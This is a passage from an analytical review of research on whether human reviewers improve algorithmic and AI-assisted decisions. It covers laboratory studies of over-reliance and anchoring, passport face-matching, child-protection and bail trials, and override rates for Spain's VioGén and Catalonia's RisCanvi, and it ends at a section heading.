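The law school questions come from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). The model alone was right 60% of the time. People who read its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those who got explanations from human experts and 48.5% for those who saw only the model's answer. Review with the model's explanations was therefore clearly more accurate than the model alone, although participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

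That success also depended on the model being poor. The participants corrected 47.5% of its errors and wrongly changed about 11% of its correct answers, which reduced errors overall because 40% of the model's answers were wrong. If the same rates applied to a system that is wrong 5% of the time, review would raise the share of errors to about 13%.

The medical figures cover only cases in which either the doctor's own answer or the model's was right, but not both. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians improved from 70.8% correct unaided to 82.6% with a language model. A citation made them much more willing to change their minds, whether or not they should have. This matters for official guidance that systems should show their sources, because a reference can reassure a reviewer who has not checked whether it supports the answer.

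*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested an arrangement in which people handle only the items where the model is unsure. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 such items, and participants accepted its wrong suggestions 61% of the time. AI help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the items the model got right, but did not significantly raise it on the items the model got wrong. If an agency sends its uncertain cases to caseworkers with the model's answer attached, they could well accept wrong answers in the same way.

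*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results for court decisions. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who never responded, so nobody contests the claim. In the study, people checked whether cases met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement. When they used the assistant, they generally did better than either people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of its mistakes. Breaking the decision into separate requirements may have helped, because a reviewer can check a specific point more easily than an overall score.

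### Anchoring on the first answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. Government software often makes this more likely by showing the system's assessment first, with buttons to confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, copied that layout from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend.

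In one experiment, 150 adults in Spain used witness testimony to judge the probability of guilt in three criminal cases. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other judged it afterwards. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

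The advantage of judging first did not last. When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at that stage. The difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and more clear-cut testimony, produced the same pattern. After seeing the advice, only 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others correctly answered all three cases in which the advice was wrong.

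Few participants accepted the wrong advice outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, 58 gave the right answer, and the other 67 chose "medium" when the evidence clearly pointed to high or low. In an agency's records, those 67 wrong decisions would look like independent disagreement with the system.

Other experiments give more support to judging before seeing the algorithm's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people estimated pretrial risk most accurately when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Agudo's team proposes going further by having the official decide, the AI offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee settle disagreements. That would take considerably more staff time.

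### Time pressure and accountability

The evidence on time pressure is less direct. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased over-reliance on automated advice. This is plausible for caseworkers with heavy caseloads, who have little time to look for information beyond what the system shows. Extra time may not always help, since some errors come from a lack of skill.

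*Computer Says No* (2021) cites research by Linda Skitka and colleagues suggesting that people who feel they must answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information. The paper suggests putting officials in direct contact with the people a decision affects. This would be expensive in a large benefits programme, but an agency could reserve it for refusals.

### Passport officers and rare errors

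Tests of passport staff show how much we can expect training and experience to help. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of thirty officers at their own desks in Sydney. Students approached with identity cards, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether a photo on a laptop showed the student. About half of the photos showed someone else.

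The officers accepted 14% of the false photos and rejected 6% of the valid ones. Length of service, which ranged from a few months to more than twenty years, made no difference to their accuracy. On a standard face-matching test, thirty officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population. Nearly all had completed a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. White and colleagues think that officers fail to learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

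A second test involved algorithmic output. Australian passport officers use face recognition software to check whether an applicant already holds a passport under another name. The software returns a list of the most similar faces on file, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave this task to 24 officers who did it in their daily work, seven specialist examiners and 48 untrained people. The officers were right on 48.1% of the lists, the untrained people on 47.6% and the specialists on 69.1%. The researchers could not tell whether training, practice or natural ability explained the specialists' advantage.

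The software made the task faster but also harder. It searched more than a million photos for the faces most similar to the applicant's, so the strangers it showed officers looked very much like the applicant.

Targets were also far more common in both tests than they are in practice. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. At the error rates from the desk test, officers checking 10,000 applications would catch 21 or 22 of the 25 frauds and wrongly reject about 600 honest applicants.

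Those rates would probably change in practice, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. This is called the *prevalence effect*. People who almost never find a target come to expect none, and need stronger evidence before they report one. In laboratory studies of identity checks cited by White and colleagues, people were worse at detecting false identities when only 10% of the checks involved one. The officers in the software test normally checked about 60 lists a day, so at the estimated rate of fraud each would see a real case about once every seven working days.

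The prevalence effect is one reason reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. A caseworker who finds a mistake in every tenth file has much more reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake in every five-hundredth. Even if reviewers also override correct advice less often, review protects less well against rare but serious mistakes, which are often the reason it is required.

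### Prompts, explanations and warnings

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice to make people think harder, on people choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. One version required an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, though they still accepted some with every design, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. An agency that adopted such prompts would therefore have to expect staff to complain and perhaps try to click through the prompts.

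Explanations have had mixed results. They made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, or for the Dutch police officers, but they helped considerably on the law school questions. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were given an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds. An explanation usually supports the system's answer, so it helps a reviewer only if the flaws in the explanation are visible.

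An alternative is to set out evidence for and against each option without arguing for one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this "evaluative" support on people who had to identify which legal provision a piece of online content violated. When the AI was wrong, people given evaluative support chose the right provision more often than those given conventional explanations. The benefit was greatest when the AI had picked a closely related provision, and much smaller when it had picked a very different one. This is useful because people did worst when the AI's choice was wrong but closely related, whichever kind of support they had.

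*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tests a system that gives people advice only when its assessment is likely to be more accurate than theirs. People made their own assessment before receiving any advice. They responded more to this occasional advice than to constant advice. The method depends on the algorithm's own estimate of when it is right, so it would not help with errors that the algorithm makes with high confidence.

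The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to play clinicians and diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells in tissue samples. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always of the same type. Students told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten. Students who had read that 80% of the recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read that 20% were wrong misclassified 13%.

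The clearest difference was between the students given no information and those who had read about the 20% error rate, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted phase. The warning did not make students reject correct advice. Knowing roughly how often the system fails was not enough by itself to keep students from following its mistakes. Those given no information estimated its error rate most accurately afterwards, yet had followed its mistakes most often. In a later experiment with a more general warning, Vicente and Matute found that people with AI support still made more errors than people without it.

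### Training, selection and planted test cases

Training is the most common remedy in official rules, but its effects are poorly understood. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019) found only one earlier published evaluation of a professional face-comparison course, from the 1970s. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* (2018) reports gains from telling people which features to compare, but these are hard to reconcile with the Sydney officers' results after a similar course. White and colleagues report modest improvements from training that tells people whether each answer was right.

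They expect selecting staff to help more. Some Sydney officers made no mistakes on a face-matching test, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%, and such differences tend to persist when people retake a test. An agency could test applicants and assign the best ones to review. This is much less certain to work for benefit claims, because matching faces is a specialised perceptual skill and reviewing a file draws on several different skills.

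Airports use another method for rare targets. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback on each inserted one. The airport also learns how many of these threats each screener catches.

White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into passport officers' lists, mainly to measure errors. If one list in twenty contained a planted match, an officer who checked 60 lists a day would see three planted matches. After about seven weeks, the passport office would have 100 results for that officer, enough to estimate the officer's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. A benefits agency could do the same with files given deliberately wrong system scores, and add files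 with correct scores to estimate how often staff wrongly override them.

Planted cases would take up 5% of staff time, and staff might learn to recognise them. The agency would also have to make sure that no planted error affected a real claimant. The method would not work for cases that depend on discretion, because they have no agreed answer. White's team did not test the idea, so it remains uncertain how much it would improve review in a government office. It would at least give agencies the two rates they now lack.

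### How an office differs from an experiment

These experiments may understate how well reviewers perform at work, because participants usually see only the information the researchers provide. This is often the same information the algorithm used, while a caseworker may know things that the system does not. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals said that their value lay in assessing a candidate's particular situation. Gaudeul and colleagues could not test that belief, because their experiment described each applicant only by a short list of characteristics.

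Other features of the experiments make reviewers look more effective than they are in practice. The system in the criminal cases was wrong a third of the time, and its errors contradicted obvious evidence. Participants were also free to disagree with the system, whereas the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Only 13 people took part in these interviews and workshops, but many officials probably feel similar pressure.

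Officials can also accept advice much more often at work than participants do in a laboratory copy of the same process. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials using RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, and say that the gap between this figure and their results needs further research. One difference is that disagreeing takes more work on the job. Participants in the experiment could change the AI's assessment with a couple of clicks, but when a Catalan official changes a RisCanvi risk level, a second person has to validate the change.

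## Field trials and natural experiments in child protection and courts

Researchers have also studied officials who use risk scores on real cases, mostly in US child protection agencies and criminal courts. They measure outcomes such as hospital visits, prison sentences and arrests, but their studies make different comparisons. If an agency shows staff a score for some families and withholds it for others, the difference in results shows whether the tool improves human decisions. Rules that require human review are based on the assumption that a person improves on the tool. Testing that assumption requires a comparison with the tool deciding alone, and agencies rarely allow it to do so.

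### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence on harm comes from a randomized trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which Grimon and Mills (2026) report in *Better Together?*. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and decided which families to investigate. They had the caller's allegation, the family's history with the agency and other records. They sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

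The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of removal into foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The score drew mostly on the family's past contact with the agency, which workers could already look up, and did not use the new allegation. The researchers randomized by household, and teams could open the score for only one of the two groups. Families reported again stayed in their original group. Managers encouraged teams to use the score but did not require it, and the teams' notes recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

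To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect, such as injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that ordinary care could have prevented. They then averaged these into a harm index. They started counting 30 days after a child entered the trial because an investigation can itself lead to treatment for a condition the child already had.

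| Outcome | Average without the tool | Change with the tool | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by construction) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

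The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The *p*-value for the fall in injuries is just above 0.05, and the one for the fall in the harm index is below it. The fall in the harm index is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children the agency removed during the trial and those it did not. All six kinds of visit became less common.

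However, the researchers had specified the six components in advance but not how to combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. When they counted each relevant visit only once, the drop was 13%, with a *p*-value of 0.10. They also found no significant change in new reports to the agency or in removals to foster care. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool reduced harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

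The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. Among the children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. This estimate was only marginally significant, but it suggests that teams became better at recognising families they could leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

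When teams had a score, they wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other children with similar scores. Grimon and Mills put the gap at 60 percentage points in their text, but their main regression implies about 43. With the tool, the gap nearly vanished, and harm to these children did not detectably rise. But the trial included only 170 Black children, under 4% of the sample, and the smallest group in this comparison had as few as 23. The change was not significant in the version of the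 test that the researchers registered in advance. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, by 55% to 82%, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

The 21% fall in injuries in Grimon and Mills's trial is an effect of giving social workers a score. They present their results as evidence for human oversight of algorithms, but people made the decisions in both groups, so the randomized comparison can't by itself show that human review reduced injuries.

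### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm alone decided which families to investigate. State law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the score, and rules one out when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the results of an algorithm-only rule from the families whose scores the teams never saw. Their rule selects the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, which keeps the number of investigations the same. They compared the rule's selections with the teams' actual decisions.

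| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's choice | Harm counted under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The harm that actually occurred |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | The harm that actually occurred |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | The harm that actually occurred, as if losing the investigation did no damage |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | The harm that actually occurred, minus an assumed benefit from investigating |

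Suppose a child scored 19, the team left the family alone, and the child's later harm was 1.2 standard deviations above average. If an investigation reduces harm by 0.5 standard deviations, the researchers count that child's harm under the algorithm as 0.7 above average. Nobody knows the true benefit of an investigation, so they repeated the calculation for a range of values.

These assumptions favour the algorithm, because they count the benefit of the investigations it would open but no harm from the ones it would drop. Children still did slightly better when people used the tool than in this best case for the algorithm, unless an investigation reduces harm by more than a full standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between children removed to foster care and the rest. Grimon and Mills conclude mainly from this that people with the tool probably outperformed the algorithm alone.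 But the difference is not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that people with the tool did about as well as a generous estimate of the algorithm's performance.

They also asked whether teams should have deferred to high scores more often. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring an investigation at that score might have helped many of them. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so such a rule could have helped much less. Relying on the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, without a larger estimated reduction in harm for those groups.

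The algorithm in this comparison was at a disadvantage because its designers had deliberately left out the allegation, which is the most relevant fact in many cases. The result is therefore weak evidence about a benefits system that already uses everything in the claimant's file.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar score in August 2016 to help hotline workers choose which reports to investigate. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. A software fault then produced wrong scores for some families, though most of the errors were small. They arose partly because database queries returned zeros for events that had happened.

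*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. This seems to have been the right decision, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

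Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They did so mainly at the top of the scale, where they rejected 43% of the mandatory flags that the fault had created, compared with 34% of all mandatory flags. Overestimates can subject families to unnecessary investigations.

This is rare evidence of staff catching real errors in real cases, and it is more favourable to human review than most of the laboratory results. But these workers could still find the correct records elsewhere in the county's system and had learned to read them before the score existed, an advantage that many reviewers lack. In this study, a score is also "wrong" if it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right data. Workers who notice that a score leaves out a family's history may not notice when the model gives that history the wrong weight.

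### The racial gap with and without human review

In a second Allegheny study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined how workers affected racial differences by comparing their choices with a rule that followed the score alone. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

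| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Human review reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children by 10.8 points compared with the tool alone. Adding the tool changed the gap by less than one point compared with workers who had no tool. Workers therefore seem to have kept the score from widening the existing gap, but not to have narrowed it. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to more investigations overall, which accounts for part of its larger gap. But the relative difference would have been larger too, with Black children investigated 36% more often than white children, compared with 16% more often when workers used the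 tool.

In a blog post about the study, GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the current report. Old records like this may raise scores more for Black families if police and courts have treated those families more harshly.

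The tool alone at first appeared more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but with the corrected data the workers were ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with later events such as foster care placement, which the decision to investigate can influence. Neither study establishes which children needed an investigation, so a smaller racial gap does not prove less harm.

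### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. To keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, the guidelines recommended an alternative for anyone who scored below a cutoff. Judges could ignore the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

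The first comparison was between defendants who scored just below the cutoff and those who scored just above it, two groups that should be alike in most other ways. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly paid attention to the score, although they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative sentence.

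Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing changes among eligible defendants with changes among ineligible ones. Incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges had shifted jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers, and there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.

One reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants, who had high scores because age strongly predicts reoffending. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

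Whether discretion reduced harm here depends on what sentencing is for. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old has not necessarily made a prediction error. Discretion was less defensible when judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. This was part of the reason racial differences in sentencing grew in the courts where the score had the most influence.

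A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions found a similar racial pattern. According to Tulane University (2024), the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes and 11% more likely for fraud, but judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. These reductions in incarceration are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, since harsher sentences for other offenders could have offset them.

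### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began giving bail judges explicit recommendations in some cases, in addition to the risk predictions they already had. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation to isolate its effect. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions had not changed.

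Albright suggests that a judge who releases someone on the system's advice may expect less blame if that person is arrested again. This reverses the usual worry about moral crumple zones, because the human can shift some of the blame to the system. A reviewer's agreement with a system therefore does not always show that they found its reasoning persuasive.

The study measures how much judges respond to advice, not whether their decisions improved. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises earlier work by Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky introduced the recommendations. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode those for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

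Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a pretrial risk score in Wisconsin. Like the Colorado trial, it tested adding a tool to human judgment, but as Grimon and Mills point out, it evaluated only one judge. It therefore can't show how much judges differ, and the largest study of bail overrides suggests that they differ a great deal.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) comes closest to testing human review itself. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

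The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge would look better simply because fewer defendants could miss court or commit a crime. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that group with the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if freed. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less by chance. Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants below a certain score and another releases 98%. Their defendants are similar on average, so the outcomes for the second judge's defendants are close to what would happen if everyone below that score went free. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%,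 and repeated this for many scores.

In this study, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These errors also hurt defendants. If judges release 830 of 1,000 people, roughly the rate in this city, an extra 2.4 points means about 20 more released people who miss court or are arrested again. Because the number in jail stays the same, about 20 more of those in jail would have done neither if released.

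Experience did not distinguish the better judges from the rest, just as passport officers' accuracy did not improve with length of service. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent felony, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

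Public scrutiny did not help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. Some laboratory research suggests that people check advice more carefully when they must answer for their decisions, but an elected judge may choose the option that is easiest to defend.

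The 2.4-point estimate depends on the assumption that preventing misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain someone. This is reasonable here because the law in this city gives bail judges no other goal, and the results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. The same method would be harder to apply to sentencing or to a benefits officer's decision about whether a family faces exceptional hardship.

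### Why social workers may have done better than judges

The contrast between the two fields is smaller than it appears. The bail study compares judges' overrides with an algorithm, while the Colorado trial compares teams that had an algorithm with teams that did not. The bail judges could have decided better with the score than without it and still have done worse than the score alone. The Colorado teams' advantage over the algorithm alone is only an estimate and is not statistically significant. The settings still differ in ways that could affect the quality of review.

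| Setting | What the score predicts | What staff could add | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Removal to foster care within two years | The new allegation | A team of about five, unanimously |
| Allegheny County | Removal to foster care or another report | The hotline call and the original records | One worker, with a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores |
| Virginia | Reoffending | A view of how much the defendant was to blame | A judge |
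| Mid-Atlantic city | Missing court or a new arrest | Details of the charges, housing and signs of mental illness | A judge, usually before the hearing |

Extra information probably matters most, but it is not enough alone. The bail judges had many facts that the algorithm ignored, and most made worse decisions when they used those facts. In child protection, the extra information was the allegation itself, which is central to whether a family needs a visit. Colorado's workers also knew from their training exactly what the score left out. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people add most where they know more than the AI.

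Whether an override helps also depends on the purpose of the decision. A bail judge in this city has the same goal as the algorithm, so an override helps only if the judge predicts misconduct better. Social workers can consider whether an investigation would do any good, while the algorithm predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care. Many of the children with the highest scores had recently had an investigation, and another might have achieved little.

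The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. In Colorado, about a quarter of the discussions took 15 minutes or more, and the tool helped most in these longer ones. Teams naturally spend longer on difficult cases, however, so this does not prove that extra time improves review. It is equally unclear whether group discussion helps. Larger teams reduced some inequalities more, but Grimon and Mills could not detect a difference in overall harm, and the agency had not assigned team sizes at random.

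Better feedback is a less convincing explanation, since social workers and judges both learn about only some of their mistakes. A social worker may never hear what happened to a family that the team left alone, and a judge doesn't find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

An agency that keeps the same review procedure could also catch fewer errors as its experienced workers retire or leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers stayed closer to the score than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool was introduced. The Allegheny workers who noticed wrong scores had similar experience to those senior colleagues.

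## What operating records show about human reviewers

Few agencies will run a trial of their reviewers, but many store both the system's output and the official's final decision. Comparing the two gives an override rate, the share of outputs that staff change. Some published rates are very low. A low rate can mean that the system is usually right or, as critics who cite these rates claim, that officials approve whatever it suggests.

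### Two Spanish systems with about 95% agreement

Police in most of Spain use software called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software weights the answers and assigns the woman one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection she gets. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) cites a 2014 study in which officers left the level unchanged in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star.

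Spain's interior ministry reformed the system in 2025. The new version drops the "no risk" level and requires officers to gather more information about the woman's circumstances in interviews, according to *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026). The paper still relies on the old 95% figure, which can't show whether the reform changed how officers use the scores.

Staff using RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, interview inmates every six months and enter risk factors, and the software returns a low, medium or high risk. About 100 "validators" then decide whether that level fits. A Catalan justice official says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is consistent with the 3.2% disagreement rate that Agudo and colleagues cite.

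Prison staff in Canada depart from their scoring tool far more often, according to parliamentary proceedings on openparliament.ca.

| System | Staff keep the output | Limits on changing it |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén (Spain) | About 95% | Officers can only raise the risk level |
| RisCanvi (Catalonia) | 95% or more | A second person must validate a change |
| Custody rating scale (Canada) | 75% | Staff can raise or lower the security level |

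The Canadian staff use their discretion more, but that doesn't make them better reviewers, since most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode.

These rates also leave out some of the staff's influence. Spanish officers decide, for example, whether a man has shown "extreme jealousy", and their answers feed into the score. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present, which might raise the risk level without an override. An officer who doubts her story could mark it as absent, which might keep the level down even though the rules forbid lowering it afterwards.

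### Reading a low override rate

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 3% of them wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 300 outputs, an override rate of 3%, and leaves no errors. A careless reviewer who changes 300 outputs at random has the same override rate but corrects only about nine errors and creates about 291 new ones, leaving about 582 in total.

In the notation used earlier, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Even an agency that knows the system's error rate *e* can't work out the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f* from the override rate alone. But the detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If a system is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers override 5% of its outputs, they have caught at most a quarter of its errors, even if every override was right. A low override rate is therefore strong evidence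 of poor review only when the system's error rate is known to be much higher than the override rate.

RisCanvi may be such a system. In Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, government sources put its success rate at 75% to 80%, without defining success. If they mean the share of prisoners it classifies correctly, then 20% to 25% of its ratings are wrong, and validators who change 5% of ratings correct at most a fifth to a quarter of those errors.

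An official report from 2014 gives more precise figures for an earlier version of the tool. It rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. Of the people it rated medium or high, 82% did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 110 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The tool would have missed 25 of them and given a medium or high rating to about 383 people who did not reoffend. A validator with perfect foresight would therefore have changed about 41% of the tool's ratings.

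Holding real validators to that standard would be unfair. A medium rating does not mean that a prisoner will reoffend. If one in five people with that rating reoffends, the rating may be reasonable for all five. Some evidence also suggests that professionals should pay attention to the score. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi on several groups, including people who use RisCanvi at work. All the groups predicted reoffending slightly more accurately with its help.

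A fairer test would compare prisoners who got the same rating from the software. If those whom validators move from low to medium reoffend more often than those they leave at low, the validators are adding information. But this test could underestimate the validators, because a higher rating may delay a prisoner's release and so prevent an offence that would have confirmed the validator's judgement.

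VioGén raises the same difficulty. According to ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of the women it rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported being harmed again. These two levels covered 87% of active cases in 2021, which suggests that in roughly 9.5% of all cases, a woman with one of these ratings was harmed again. Officers change only about 5% of ratings, so even if every change had raised the rating of one of these women, they could have identified little more than half of them. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from different years, and nobody could have known in advance who all these women were.

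Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 of those deaths, and 55 of the women (56%) had a negligible or low rating. Sanz Gallardo divides the 55 by all 247 deaths instead, which gives 22%. In 2021, 87% of active cases had those ratings, well above 56%, so the ratings probably did carry some information about the risk of homicide. To judge the officers, we would need to know whether they had information that should have led them to raise the 55 ratings, and these totals don't include that.

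The interior ministry disputes Eticas' work on VioGén. Ministry sources objected, in an elDiario.es report republished by the AI Incident Database, that the audit drew on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. They also confirmed that the ministry had refused Eticas access to its data. The small number of interviews is a good reason not to generalise from them, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure, which comes from the earlier study and from officials.

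### Records that distinguish agreement from rubber-stamping

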